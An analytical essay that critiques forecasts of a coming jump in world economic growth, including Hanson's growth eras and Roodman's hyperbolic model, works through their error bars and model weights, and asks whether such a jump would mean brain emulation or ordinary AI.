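HYDE, a widely used database that takes most of its early figures from the atlas, gives an uncertainty of 75% for year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE. The table applies the 75% range to Kremer's population figure for year 1 and leaves his other two figures unchanged, at 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500.

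| Population in year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million | 2,900 years | 450 years |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 298 million | 1,610 years | 2,920 years |

Growth after year 1 sped up, as a hyperbolic trend requires, if Kremer's figure is used, but slowed down if the highest figure is used. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defends continuous acceleration in the forum discussion but provisionally accepts that errors in the year 1 figure are large enough to remove this piece of evidence.

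The prehistoric figures are even weaker. Hanson's earliest point, ten thousand people in 2 million BCE, comes from genetics. A commenter in the same discussion warns that geneticists usually estimate an "effective" population, which reflects genetic diversity and can shrink while the number of people grows, for instance when one tribe wipes out another. Kremer's series has 125,000 people in 1 million BCE. Growing from there to 4 million takes 5 doublings, compared with 8.6 from ten thousand. Substituting Kremer's figure alone in Hanson's preferred model would move his date based on the hunting era from 2075 to about 2052.

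### Did growth accelerate before the industrial revolution?

Growth clearly rose around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel asked whether this rise continued a trend that began with farming, as Kremer thought, or was a single break. He fitted the hyperbolic equation to population estimates, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later data step by step. With data up to 1700, his estimate of B, the strength of the link between size and growth, has a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. The estimate becomes clearly greater than zero only when the data extend to around 1750.

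The result depends partly on how he weighted the data. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the period, mainly because of one data point covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that point, he again found no evidence of acceleration before roughly the industrial revolution.

An estimate that includes the modern data, such as Roodman's 0.55 for the whole record, can't by itself distinguish a long trend of accelerating growth from a single jump in the growth rate, because both produce a positive B. If population had stood still until 1700 and grown by 2% a year ever since, the fitted B would be above zero, even though growth never accelerated within either period.

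In his reply, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, when what matters is whether it exceeds zero. With a B of 0.55, growth still rises with size and the curve still reaches infinity. Garfinkel calls this "a completely valid criticism". Even so, the interval for B up to 1700 runs from below zero almost to Roodman's own value, so the early data can't establish the acceleration he describes or do much to rule it out.

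Roodman also complains that hardly anyone in the debate says what would count as a bad fit. Any curve can fit any data if its author treats every miss as noise. A fair test must specify how the noise should behave, for example that a miss in one period shouldn't help predict the next. Roodman did this for his own model, and the results partly counted against it. Fitted to world product up to 1700, the model gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He concedes that growth may be best seen as accelerating in episodes.

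He still finds Hanson's alternative poorly grounded in theory. In a sum of exponentials, growth depends on the date and not on the state of the economy. Taken literally, the sum implies that an industrial sector already existed two million years ago and only recently became large enough to measure.

Because the figures are so poor, Garfinkel gives more weight to what historians know about how people worked and traded. He finds that most prominent economic historians think the way economies grow changed during the industrial revolution. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, and expensive labour and cheap coal together made it profitable to develop machines. The industrial revolution's start in Britain also fits badly with a theory based on population size, because China had roughly 30 times as many people but historians usually think it made negligible technological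 progress during the same period.

Christiano replies that a lead of a few centuries is ordinary noise in a model that covers ten thousand years. He also cites estimates that Europe's population grew by about 60% between 1000 and 1500 and by another 60% by 1700, which suggests that growth was speeding up well before factories appeared. He points out that a model with three eras has many more parameters than Roodman's, so it should fit the past better even if it is wrong.

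If Christiano is right about the noise, the acceleration is real but its timing is largely due to chance. Garfinkel notes that when Roodman reran his model from 10,000 BCE, growth took off before year 1 in about a quarter of the runs. Even a forecaster who knew the correct equation could have misdated the industrial revolution by many centuries.

### What distinct phases imply about the next one

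In Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Ege Erdil defends the view that the economy moves through distinct phases. He treats the changes to farming and to industry as the only comparable cases and considers both abrupt by the standards of the time. The change to farming took about 1,000 years, whereas output had previously doubled every 100,000 years or so. The change to industry took about 200 years, and output had been doubling every 1,000 years before it.

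Critics who favour continuous acceleration answered with estimates for Britain, where output grew by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, before growth rose to about 2%. At 0.6%, output doubles in about 116 years, far faster than in a typical farming society, so Britain seems to have spent three centuries between the two phases. Erdil accepted that the British figures supported a smoother account and said the picture was less clear than he had thought.

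His essay also goes further than Hanson's paper, by turning past eras into probabilities. Erdil assumes that an era has the same chance of ending in each doubling of output, and that this chance is unknown but the same for every era. He then uses the 8.9 doublings of foraging, the 7.5 of farming and the 10 so far of industry. In his calculation, the chance that the industrial era lasts at least x more doublings works out as

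(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

where 26.4 is the sum of the three counts. The formula gives a 14% chance that the era ends within two doublings, which matches the figure Erdil reports. The chance of ending reaches 50% after about 11 doublings, or 220 years if output doubles every 20 years. Erdil also gives a simpler estimate, in which the era has a fixed 10% chance of ending in each doubling, and there the median is about 7 doublings, or 140 years. Both are much later than Hanson's "within a century".

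Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for a few extremely long eras. With the same three counts, the median rises to about 175 further doublings, enough to multiply world product by more than 10^52. He rejects this version because such long eras would probably exceed physical limits. That physical argument is sensible, but the historical record has too few completed eras, only two, to show which distribution is right.

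A simple check on counting doublings is to ask what it would have predicted in the past. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had known Hanson's figures for the earlier eras and expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting. Farming took over in 4856 BCE and output then doubled every 909 years, so the forecast would have been

8.9 × 909 ≈ 8,090 years

which puts the change to industry in about 3235 CE. Hanson's preferred model puts it in 2020, and most historians would say it began in the eighteenth century. The forecast is therefore at least 1,200 years late, but by the model's date it is wrong by only 1.3 doublings. At 20 years per doubling, the same error today would be about 26 years. That looks encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two eras, and chance could easily produce one match that close.

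The dispute over shape matters less if the question is only whether growth might jump again. Garfinkel says that a person who counts two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. Holden Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, that a growth explosion this century remains plausible whether history accelerated steadily or in steps, though steps make the case somewhat weaker. But he sees no strong reason to think that the steps are regularly timed, as they would have to be to support a date.

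### How the forecasts have fared against later data

In Hanson's test on data up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials did better than the combination. It forecast 35-fold growth over the next century, compared with the combination's 22-fold, and actual growth was 37-fold. The actual figure includes an adjustment by De Long for new kinds of goods, such as cars and antibiotics. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went on things that didn't exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary.

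Without the adjustment, De Long's world product grew only 19-fold in the twentieth century. The adjustment doubles the century's measured growth, a bigger change than the difference between the two forecasts, so the test is poor evidence that one model is better than the other. The unadjusted figure doesn't make the 22-fold forecast the better one, because Hanson fitted both models to adjusted figures, and unadjusted ones would have lowered both forecasts.

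It also provides little evidence about when eras end, since no new era began between 1900 and 2000. The more relevant result is that adding another century of data, much better than the ancient figures, moved the date when industry takes over in the combination from about 2060 to 2020.

Growth since 1980 is a harder test of the combination model, in which the doubling time falls steadily towards 6.3 years. The model implies that the doubling time averaged about 14 years between 1980 and 2023, and that output grew almost ninefold. By Hanson's later figures in Overcoming Bias, output has doubled every 24 years on average since 1980, reaching about three and a half times its 1980 level. His average since 1961 is 20 years, so growth has slowed, while the model predicts that it would speed up.

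Part of the gap may come from measurement, because standard figures for world product have no special adjustment for new goods. If De Long's adjustment had kept growing as it did between 1980 and 2000, it would account for about a third of the missing doublings. The slowdown also appears in the adjusted series that Hanson used, so he could have seen it when he made the forecast. In that series, output doubled every 12.7 years between 1950 and 1970 and every 17.8 years between 1980 and 2000.

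This miss seriously weakens the case for the dates of 2067 and 2075, which depend on the assumption that industry will double output every 6.3 years. If each doubling takes 24 years, 7.6 doublings from 2020, the same number as in the farming era, would end in about 2202. Refitting the model to slower growth would probably move the starting date as well.

The slowdown is easier to reconcile with the idea of eras than with continuous acceleration. We would expect fairly steady growth in the middle of an era, and a new era could still follow. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend in De Long's data, although extending that trend would suggest a massive increase in the coming century.

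Hanson's hyperbolic curve, which he included only for comparison, failed more completely because it reached infinity in 2004. It was already wrong when he published it. By the time-left formula, a curve with a B of 1 that is four years from infinity must be growing by 25% a year, several times the actual rate in 2000. The failure rules out that curve but not every hyperbolic model, since Roodman's has a smaller B, allows for random shocks and gives a later date.

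Three of Hanson's ten sample dates for the next era, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he listed them in 2000, so they aren't predictions that later failed. But 1976 and 1996 are evidence against the method that produced them, which measures an era by how much it has raised total output. Counting from industry's takeover instead gave dates still in the future. A forecasting method is hard to refute if it allows several ways to count and keeps the ones that haven't failed yet.

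We also can't infer much from ordinary growth today about a jump several decades away. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects the change to a new era to take about five years. Erdil makes a similar estimate on Metaculus, inferring from past transitions that the first signs appear less than half a doubling time before the change, or under ten years at the present rate. The earliest of Hanson's dates that was still in the future when he wrote is 2032. If that year passes without a jump, six later dates will remain, the last in 2162.

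## How wide the error bars must be

Hanson gives no interval for his ten sample dates, and Roodman gives a narrow one for his explosion date of 2047. Neither shows how far off a forecast could be. A date inferred from growth can be wrong because of errors in the data, imprecise coefficients, chance events, the wrong model, or a mistaken inference from growth to emulation. Published intervals usually cover only some of these sources of error.

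### Five sources of error

Some of the historical figures may be wrong. Hanson's population of half a million for 750,000 BCE comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that the land area and population density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million, and when he asked, Weiss assumed the paper contained a mistake. If 9.65 million were right, the population would have shrunk by more than half before farming began.

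Large errors in the data needn't move a forecast date very far. When Roodman scaled down all his output figures, the oldest by 63% and the newest by 1%, his median date moved only from 2047 to 2050. Scaling them up by matching factors moved it to 2043. But he changed every figure in the same direction. An overestimate for year 1 combined with an underestimate for 1500 would distort the growth rates between them much more.

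Roodman's preferred fit uses only 35 observations, so its coefficients would be imprecise even with perfect data. His standard error of eight years covers this imprecision, and Coefficient Giving converts it into a 95% range for the median date, 16 years either side of 2047. The actual date would vary around the median even if the coefficients were exactly right, because a plague or an early invention can shift the whole growth path.

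The choice of model can matter far more. Hanson's two 1998 forecasts, one from savings and one from growth eras, differed by about a century.

Inferring the date of the first emulation from a forecast jump in growth widens the error bars further, because the delay between the emulation and the jump is unknown and something else could cause the jump.

When errors are independent, their typical sizes combine by squares and not by simple addition. An error of 10 years and one of 50 years give:

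√(10² + 50²) ≈ 51 years

Eliminating the smaller error would improve the forecast by only one year, so better Bronze Age population figures would hardly help a forecaster who doesn't know which growth model to use.

### Six doublings at three speeds

Hanson's 2008 forecast in IEEE Spectrum is simple enough to show how errors in the inputs affect the date:

date = 2008 + (N − n) × D

Here N is the number of doublings in the whole industrial era, n is the number already completed and D is how many years each one takes. Hanson puts N at 16 and n at 10, which leaves six doublings. His date of 2075 allows about 11 years for each, but he gives 15 in the article, and the average since 1980 is about 24.

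The table gives the dates at all three speeds, and also for totals two doublings lower and higher.

| Doublings in the whole era | About 11 years each | 15 years each | 24 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2053 | 2068 | 2104 |
| 16 | 2075 | 2098 | 2152 |
| 18 | 2097 | 2128 | 2200 |

An error of one-eighth in the total, combined with doubt about the pace, spreads the date over nearly 150 years.

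The count of ten completed doublings is also an estimate. In the model that sums four growth modes, Hanson estimates that industry had completed just over 6.3 doublings by 2000, which makes about 6.8 by 2008. If the count was 6.8 in 2008, the sixteenth doubling would end in about 2146 instead of 2098.

The pace of growth is also hard to predict. Econlib's *Nonlinear Think* (2004), a blog post about Hanson's forecast, asked how wrong a forecaster in 1900 would have been to project past growth over the next century. One reader answered with American growth rates of 3.97% a year for the nineteenth century and 3.34% for the twentieth. At the first rate an economy doubles 5.6 times in a century, and at the second 4.7 times. A forecaster who assumed the nineteenth-century rate and expected an event after 5.6 doublings would have dated it about 18 years too early. World growth has been less steady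 than American growth.

### An interval from three past eras

Hanson compares industry with one past era at a time. The calculation below instead treats the three past eras as a small sample and gives a prediction interval. It is only an illustration, and Hanson didn't do it himself. It uses his 2008 counts of 7 doublings for farming, 9 for hunting and 16 for brain growth.

1. **Take logarithms.** An era can't have a negative number of doublings, and the difference between 5 and 10 matters more than the difference between 35 and 40. The natural logarithms are 1.946, 2.197 and 2.773. Their mean is 2.305, which corresponds to 10.0 doublings.
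2. **Measure the spread.** The standard deviation of the three logarithms is 0.424.
3. **Widen it for a single new era.** The forecaster has to allow for the new era's own variation as well as for error in the mean. This gives 0.424 × √(1 + 1/3) = 0.489, twice the standard error of the mean alone.
4. **Use Student's t distribution.** Statisticians use it when they have had to estimate the spread from a few observations. Its tails are fatter than those of the normal bell curve, especially in small samples. Three observations leave two degrees of freedom, and the chance of a value below t is then 1/2 + t / (2√(2 + t²)).
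5. **Rule out what hasn't happened.** Industry had already completed ten doublings by 2008. The distribution gives a 50.2% chance of more than ten, so the forecaster keeps that half and rescales it to 100%.

Before the last step, the 80% interval runs from 4 to 25 doublings and the 95% interval from 1.2 to 82. After it, the median is 14.92 doublings, and the 80% interval runs from 10.72 to 41.7. At 15 years per doubling, the median date is:

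2008 + (14.92 − 10) × 15 ≈ 2082

The same sum gives 2019 and 2484 for the ends of the 80% interval.

No new era had begun by 2026. At 15 years per doubling, the current era had by then completed another 1.2 doublings, so the forecaster must also rule out every era length between 10 and 11.2 doublings.

| Starting point and pace | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump by 2008, 15 years per doubling | 2019 | 2082 | 2484 |
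| No jump by 2026, 15 years per doubling | 2037 | 2104 | 2587 |
| No jump by 2026, 24 years per doubling | 2043 | 2148 | 2867 |

Eighteen years without a jump delay the median by 22 years, from 2082 to 2104. The forecaster doesn't know how long eras usually last, and each such decade makes a long era more plausible. But the absence of a jump so far is weak evidence, since the 2008 calculation gave only a 16% chance of one by 2026.

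The upper ends shouldn't be taken literally. By the last date in the table, the economy would have to double 35 more times, to over 30 billion times its current size. Physical limits would probably end growth long before then, but that is no reason to expect the next era sooner.

The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. This calculation gives a median of about five more doublings, whereas Erdil's assumption that every doubling has the same unknown chance of ending the era gives about eleven.

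### Can such different eras form one sample?

The best argument for pooling the eras is that their lengths are similar when measured in doublings, though not by any other obvious measure. Brain growth lasted about 550 million years and farming about 7,000, a ratio of roughly 80,000 to one, but the number of doublings in each differs only by a factor of about 2.3. If the size of an economy triggers the next era, as Hanson supposes, doublings are the right unit.

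But the figure for brains depends on the choice of measure. Since animals became common, the mass of the largest animal has doubled about 8 times, and brain size relative to body size has doubled 11 times. Hanson combined these two trends into the absolute size of the largest brain, which gives 16 doublings.

Using relative brain size instead gives a sample of 7, 9 and 11. Repeating the 2008 calculation with those numbers moves the median from 2082 to 2041 and makes the 80% interval 2013 to 2200. There is no biological reason to prefer either measure as a guide to economic eras.

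There is too little data for a statistical test to settle whether the brain era belongs in the sample. If all three eras came from one distribution, a third value at least as far from 7 and 9 doublings as 16 is would occur about 19% of the time, which is no reason to exclude the brain era. But at the usual 5% threshold, the test would exclude that era only if it had at least 126 doublings or fewer than about half a doubling.

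Dropping brain growth leaves the two eras of human economic growth, with 7 and 9 doublings. As of 2008, the median forecast becomes 2064, with an 80% interval from 2014 to about 3970. The interval is this wide, even though 7 and 9 are close, because two observations give almost no information about how much eras vary, and Student's t with one degree of freedom has very heavy tails. If the forecaster also accounts for no new era having begun by 2026, the median moves to 2110, slightly later than with brain growth included.

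The three-era interval is more useful as a measure of uncertainty, because it shows that Hanson's counts are compatible with both a jump in the 2030s and no jump for several centuries. The earlier median for the two human eras is not evidence of a better forecast.

### Why one model gives a much narrower range

Roodman's paper gives a formula for the spread of explosion dates. Because his estimate of the loss of productive capacity is almost zero, the formula comes very close to:

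years from 2019 to explosion = 651 / G

The number 651 comes from output in 2019 and the fitted coefficients. G is a random draw from a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, with a mean of 23.8. At the median, G is about 23.4, so the explosion comes about 28 years after 2019. The other percentiles, calculated the same way, are:

| Chance of explosion | By |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2039 |
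| 10% | 2041 |
| 50% | 2047 |
| 90% | 2056 |
| 95% | 2059 |

These dates allow only for chance events. If we add the error in the coefficients, and treat the two sources of error as independent and roughly normal, the 95% range is about 2027 to 2067.

Roodman's 80% range in the table is 15 years wide, compared with 465 years for the three eras as of 2008. His is much narrower because he assumes one equation has governed the economy since 10,000 BCE, so each of his 35 observations helps to estimate the same few coefficients. The era calculation counts thousands of years of farming as one observation.

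The extra precision is real only if the equation is right. When Roodman stopped his data in 2000, the median explosion date was 2031. Adding the figures for 2010 and 2019 moved it to 2047, a shift of 16 years, or twice the standard error he reports for the full series.

Correcting the starting growth rate has a larger effect. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, examines when yearly growth would reach 30%. The original model gives a median of 2043 but also implies 7% growth in 2020. Lowering 2020 growth to 3.5%, the average of the previous twenty years, moves the median to about 2075. Lowering it to 2%, closer to recent growth in the richest countries, moves the median to 2110 or later. The colleague warns that these adjustments may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow, but even the smaller one moves the median by 32 years,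 about twice the width of Roodman's 80% range.

The range also assumes that shocks are independent, so that good and bad years largely cancel out. Twenty-five independent yearly shocks of 1% typically add up to about 5%, but 25 shocks in the same direction add up to 25%. Growth has fallen steadily further behind Roodman's predictions since 1960, which looks more like shocks in the same direction.

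Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the same kind of mistake. They gave a margin of 5.5 years for the date when population would become infinite, but on that date the projected explosion was still more than 110 years away, over twenty times their margin.

### A chance of one in 10^69

Roodman's preferred fit gives a probability of about 10^-69 that world product never explodes. This is the chance that bad luck alone would prevent an explosion if the equation held forever.

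Even on those terms, the estimated probability of avoiding an explosion is very unstable. Its standard error is about fifty times the estimate. Fitting the same equation to other selections of the historical data gives values from 7 × 10^-44 to 4 × 10^-154. The probability depends heavily on the rate at which the economy loses productive capacity, and the fitted rate is indistinguishable from zero. If the rate were exactly zero, the probability would be zero too.

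Doubt about the equation matters far more than any of these differences. Suppose a forecaster gives the equation a 99% chance of being right, and thinks an explosion is as likely as not if it is wrong. The chance of no explosion is then:

0.99 × 10^-69 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

That is one in 200, and almost all of it comes from the small chance that the equation is wrong. Given the slowdown since 1960, 99% is far too much confidence in the equation.

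The same equation can give nearly as high a probability to something that didn't happen. When Roodman fitted it to all his data since one million BCE, it gave a 97.8% chance that the human economy would never take off. He suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, and that only a lucky species could be here to notice. Alternatively, the model may be substantially incomplete, which he says it surely is.

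### Putting several models together

One way to allow for doubt about the model is to give several models a weight each and average their probabilities. The example below uses three:

- **Growth in eras.** This is the three-era calculation with no jump by 2026 and 24 years per doubling.
- **Continuous acceleration.** This is Roodman's equation running at half speed from 2019, which roughly matches the growth of recent decades and has a median of 2075. Its spread allows only for chance events.
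- **No jump.** Growth continues at roughly its present rate or slows down.

The case without a jump has good support. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts growth in income per person in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up. However, it also argues that advanced AI could produce growth above 30%. The colleague who adjusted Roodman's model prefers models in which ideas get harder to find, unless AI or something similar restores the old loop. These models can explain both the acceleration before 1900 and the steady growth since, and they imply that growth will slow gradually once population stops rising.

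Nobody knows the right weights, so the last two columns use different ones to show how much the choice matters. Each column gives its weights in the order eras, acceleration, no jump.

| Chance of a jump by | Eras | Acceleration | No jump | Weights 40%, 20%, 40% | Weights 40%, 40%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 14% | under 1% | 0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 2075 | 26% | 52% | 0% | 21% | 31% |
| 2100 | 36% | 96% | 0% | 33% | 53% |
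| 2150 | 51% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 2200 | 61% | 100% | 0% | 44% | 64% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2330 with the first set of weights and in about 2094 with the second. Moving a fifth of the weight from one model to another changes the median by more than two centuries, although the chance of a jump by 2050 stays the same. A list of probabilities by date is therefore much less misleading here than a median.

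Ordinary growth data will improve the weights only slowly. Someone who in 2008 gave 50% to the era model, at 15 years per doubling, and 50% to no jump at all should have lowered the era model's weight only to 46% by 2026. Acceleration is easier to test because it implies a noticeable rise in growth well before any explosion.

These are only the chances of a jump in growth. For a forecaster who thinks emulation would be the cause in 30% of cases, the 33% chance of a jump by 2100 implies about a 10% chance of one caused by emulation. Emulation could also arrive without a jump, and none of these models gives a probability for that.

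## Whether a jump in growth would mean brain emulation

A forecaster who wants to date emulation from a jump in growth needs the probability that emulation causes the jump. The 30% used above was only an example. Hanson argues that the probability is high because only something that replaces human labour could multiply the growth rate of the whole economy, emulations would replace it, and ordinary AI would take much longer to do so. His argument about labour is still fairly convincing, but his comparison with AI is much less plausible now than when he made it.

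### Why replacing workers differs from improving an industry

Suppose an invention makes everything in one sector free, and people go on consuming goods in the same proportions. If the sector used a share s of the economy's resources, those resources can now expand everything else, and output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Hanson's example in IEEE Spectrum is radical nanotechnology, which he expected to do no more than cut the cost of capital for manufacturing. Manufacturing was then less than 10% of the American economy, so even if manufactured goods became free, output would rise only once, by about 11%.

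Labour accounts for about two-thirds of income, so by the same calculation free labour would triple output. That would be a one-time gain of about 1.6 doublings, and a new era needs the gains to continue. Hanson gives three reasons why they would. Factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can produce human ones, which he thinks could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the price of workers that run on computers would too. A fast-growing economy would also use more computers and spend more on improving them.

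Machines have replaced workers for centuries without any such effect. Hanson attributes this to machines taking over some tasks while making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars cost saddle makers and stable hands their income in the 1920s but raised the pay of machinists and designers. An emulation would be about as good as a person at nearly everything, so once it was cheap enough, it would compete for most jobs at about the same time.

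Software that masters one task after another would displace people more gradually than emulations would, so a growth rate that climbs over several decades would fit ordinary AI better. A sudden jump wouldn't prove that emulation was the cause, because AI might also reach human level at most tasks within a few years.

It is harder to show that nothing else could raise growth so much. In 1750, spinning cotton and pumping water out of coal mines were a tiny part of the world economy, and someone who judged inventions by the size of their sector would have dismissed both. Replacing labour is a strong candidate for causing the next jump, but we can't conclude from the size of today's sectors that it is the only one.

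The argument also doesn't favour emulation over other machines that can do the same work. Hanson writes that computer-like machines seem enough for very rapid growth if they can do most important mental tasks as well as humans. Emulation would be the likely cause of a jump in growth only if it arrived before other machines that could do this.

### How Hanson put ordinary AI centuries away

At a 2012 conference, Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked a few people with twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time towards human-level abilities. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that they roughly shared his own guess of 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson accordingly wrote in *The Age of Em* that half of AI's subfields would need about two to four centuries to reach human level, and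 that a broadly capable AI would probably need longer.

He kept asking experts until 2017 and added their answers to the post. The table groups the answers and extrapolates each one at a constant pace, subtracting the twenty years that had already passed.

| Progress towards human level in 20 years | Fields | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Already past it | Constraint satisfaction (two experts) | 0 |
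| 20% | Natural language processing | 80 |
| 10% | Knowledge representation, constraint reasoning, language | 180 |
| 5% | Analogical reasoning, early vision, big data analysis, robotics | 380 |
| Under 1% | Computer-assisted training, robotic grasping | Over 1,980 |
| Under 0.5% | Explanations that humans can understand | Over 3,980 |

Hanson asked about each field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick areas in hindsight because they had done well. That was a sensible precaution, but it couldn't make up for a sample of about fifteen people he happened to meet.

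AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same calculation to Hanson's experts and to a larger sample of 107 machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Counting from 2020, the experts' answers implied a median of 372 years to human-level AI, while the researchers' answers implied 36. Experience accounts for part of the gap. Answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their field implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24.

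Hanson prefers the judgment of veteran researchers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people who have seen many problems and techniques know better how much remains to be done, and are less likely to conclude from one impressive result that the rest will soon follow. He still put AI at least a century away. He also distrusted researchers who put it about fifty years away, because they gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs.

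The inconsistency is a good reason to doubt those dates, but the veterans' estimates are also flawed, because someone who has worked in a field for twenty years averages recent progress with the slower progress before it. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was speeding up, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's sample who answered.

The result depends heavily on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a field covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, and made twice as much progress in the second decade as in the first. At its average pace over those twenty years, it would need another 180 years to finish. If the pace keeps doubling every decade, it will have covered about 23% of the distance after ten more years, 50% after twenty and all of it after just under thirty.

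Hanson did not hold emulation to the same standard. In IEEE Spectrum, he extended the exponential trends in computing and brain scanning and expected both to be good enough within a few decades. He thought the cell models might take longer but saw no reason why the missing ones should be harder than those already made. Assuming a constant pace would have given an absurd answer. In the forty years since researchers published the first wiring map, they have imaged about 0.00007% of a human brain in comparable detail, and at that rate imaging a whole brain would take about 57 million years.

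### What AI can do in late 2026

The estimates for language are the easiest to check. The expert who in 2013 reported 20% progress implied human-level ability in about 2093, and the one who in 2016 reported 10% implied 2196. The second expert correctly noted that progress had accelerated over the previous five years.

Both dates now look far too late. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, lists writing, diagnosis and research among the tasks AI already does, and calls its programming spectacular. He thinks a lot of knowledge work could be automated even if AI stopped improving.

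80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews the year's evidence on how close human-level AI is. That evidence includes a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, a steep rise in AI revenue, and signs that AI may be starting to build itself.

However, AI still struggles to run a business, and 80,000 Hours gives four reasons why human-level AI could be a long way off.

For emulation to come first, though, AI would have to stay below human level for another two decades if human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date, and for nearly four if it arrives in 2064, Sandberg's median. AI research might stall for that long, but a forecaster would need a specific reason to expect it, and the reason Hanson gave no longer holds.

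Hanson has since become less specific about emulation. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he calls AI the most likely cause of the next transition, perhaps as brain emulations but perhaps "in more alien forms". He allows "the next few centuries" for it. His more recent post *AI is Acceleration* discusses what happens to wages once AIs can do almost all human work, and mentions ems in brackets as another population that could grow very fast. He adds that recent events haven't taught us much more about the social effects of future AI. Most of the twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October 2026 are about culture and morality, and none has emulation in its title.

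This is a defensible retreat, but it gives up the link that turned a date for the next era into a date for emulation.

### Whether growth has sped up yet

So far AI has not produced anything like a new growth mode. The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, which is lower than its figure for 2025 and far below the pace of an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

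A modest rise in growth wouldn't by itself show that AI was replacing workers. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside later does anybody's job. Output per hour worked and workers' share of income would be better signs, and both should change sharply if machines replaced labour on the scale Hanson describes.

Garicano told Persuasion that AI has so far helped workers more than it has replaced them. The amount of work for translators hasn't dropped, even though translation looks like a solved problem, and he sees no big fall in programming jobs either.

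Economists disagree about how much AI will speed up growth. Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who now leads research at the AI company Anthropic, warns that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). Garicano expects AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution, but not to produce the growth rates that people in Silicon Valley predict. He gives the example of cancer drugs, which would still need years of trials and regulatory approval however quickly AI invented them.

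If a drug takes four years to tie to a compound and eight more to test and get approved, finding the compound instantly would save only a third of the time. Emulated chemists would have to wait for the trials too, so such delays make a jump less likely whether the technology is emulation or AI. Emulation has an advantage over AI only if growth is held back by mental work that people can do and AI can't. The longer such work remains, the more likely emulation is to cause the jump.

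### What AI would do to the prospects for emulation

If AI causes the jump, emulation might follow quickly. By Hanson's reckoning, if emulation is 60 years away at the present pace, it needs about 2.5 more doublings of the economy. Those would take two and a half years if AI cut the doubling time to one year, or about eleven weeks if AI cut it to a month. Hanson has applied the same reasoning to the case where emulation comes first. If ordinary AI needs three centuries at the present pace and emulations arrive halfway through, he expects ten doublings to remain, which an economy of emulations could complete in ten months.

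Laboratory work probably couldn't keep up with such an economy, even if AI did all the analysis. Nerve cells grown for an experiment can take months to mature. Researchers would also want to test the whole procedure on mice before using it on a human brain, because scanning destroys the brain and they couldn't rescan it for information they had missed. A delay of several years between very capable AI and brain emulation therefore seems more plausible than one of a few weeks.

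Money would be less of an obstacle. At today's prices, the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion, or less than 0.1% of a year's world product. After world product had doubled three more times, that share would be about 0.01% even if the price hadn't fallen, and a foundation or a rich individual might pay for the map without expecting a profit.

Cheap AI could also remove the commercial reason to build emulations. By Schons's estimate, a human brain made of the simplest model neurons needs about 20,000 GPUs to run. If each rents for $2 an hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour, 200 times the wage of an employee paid $200 an hour. For the emulation to cost $20 an hour, computing would have to become 2,000 times cheaper, which would take about 22 years if its price halved every two years. AI would run on the same cheaper computers, so an emulation would still have to do something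 that AI couldn't do for less.

Hanson has argued that a jump in growth could mean brain emulation. He expects emulated brains (ems) to win back many jobs that people had lost to machines, once ems can run on the same hardware as other software. His reason is that he thinks brains combine their abilities in a way that is hard to match with programs built from separate parts. This argument was more persuasive when AI consisted of many separate programs. A single language model now writes, translates, programs and proves theorems, so the advantage he describes has become much smaller.

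People might still want emulations for reasons unrelated to work. Some would hope to survive their own deaths, and neuroscientists would want to study a brain they could stop, copy and restart. These motives could be enough to produce a first emulation, but hardly billions of them. AI may therefore lead to an earlier first emulation while making an economy run by emulations less likely.

### The forecast as a sum

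A probability for emulation has to include the cases in which it arrives without causing a jump in growth. For any given year:

chance of emulation = J × c + J × (1 − c) × a + (1 − J) × b

J is the chance of a jump by that year, and c is the chance that emulation causes it. The other two terms cover emulations that don't cause a jump. a is the chance of emulation by that year if something else has caused a jump, and b is the chance if there has been no jump.

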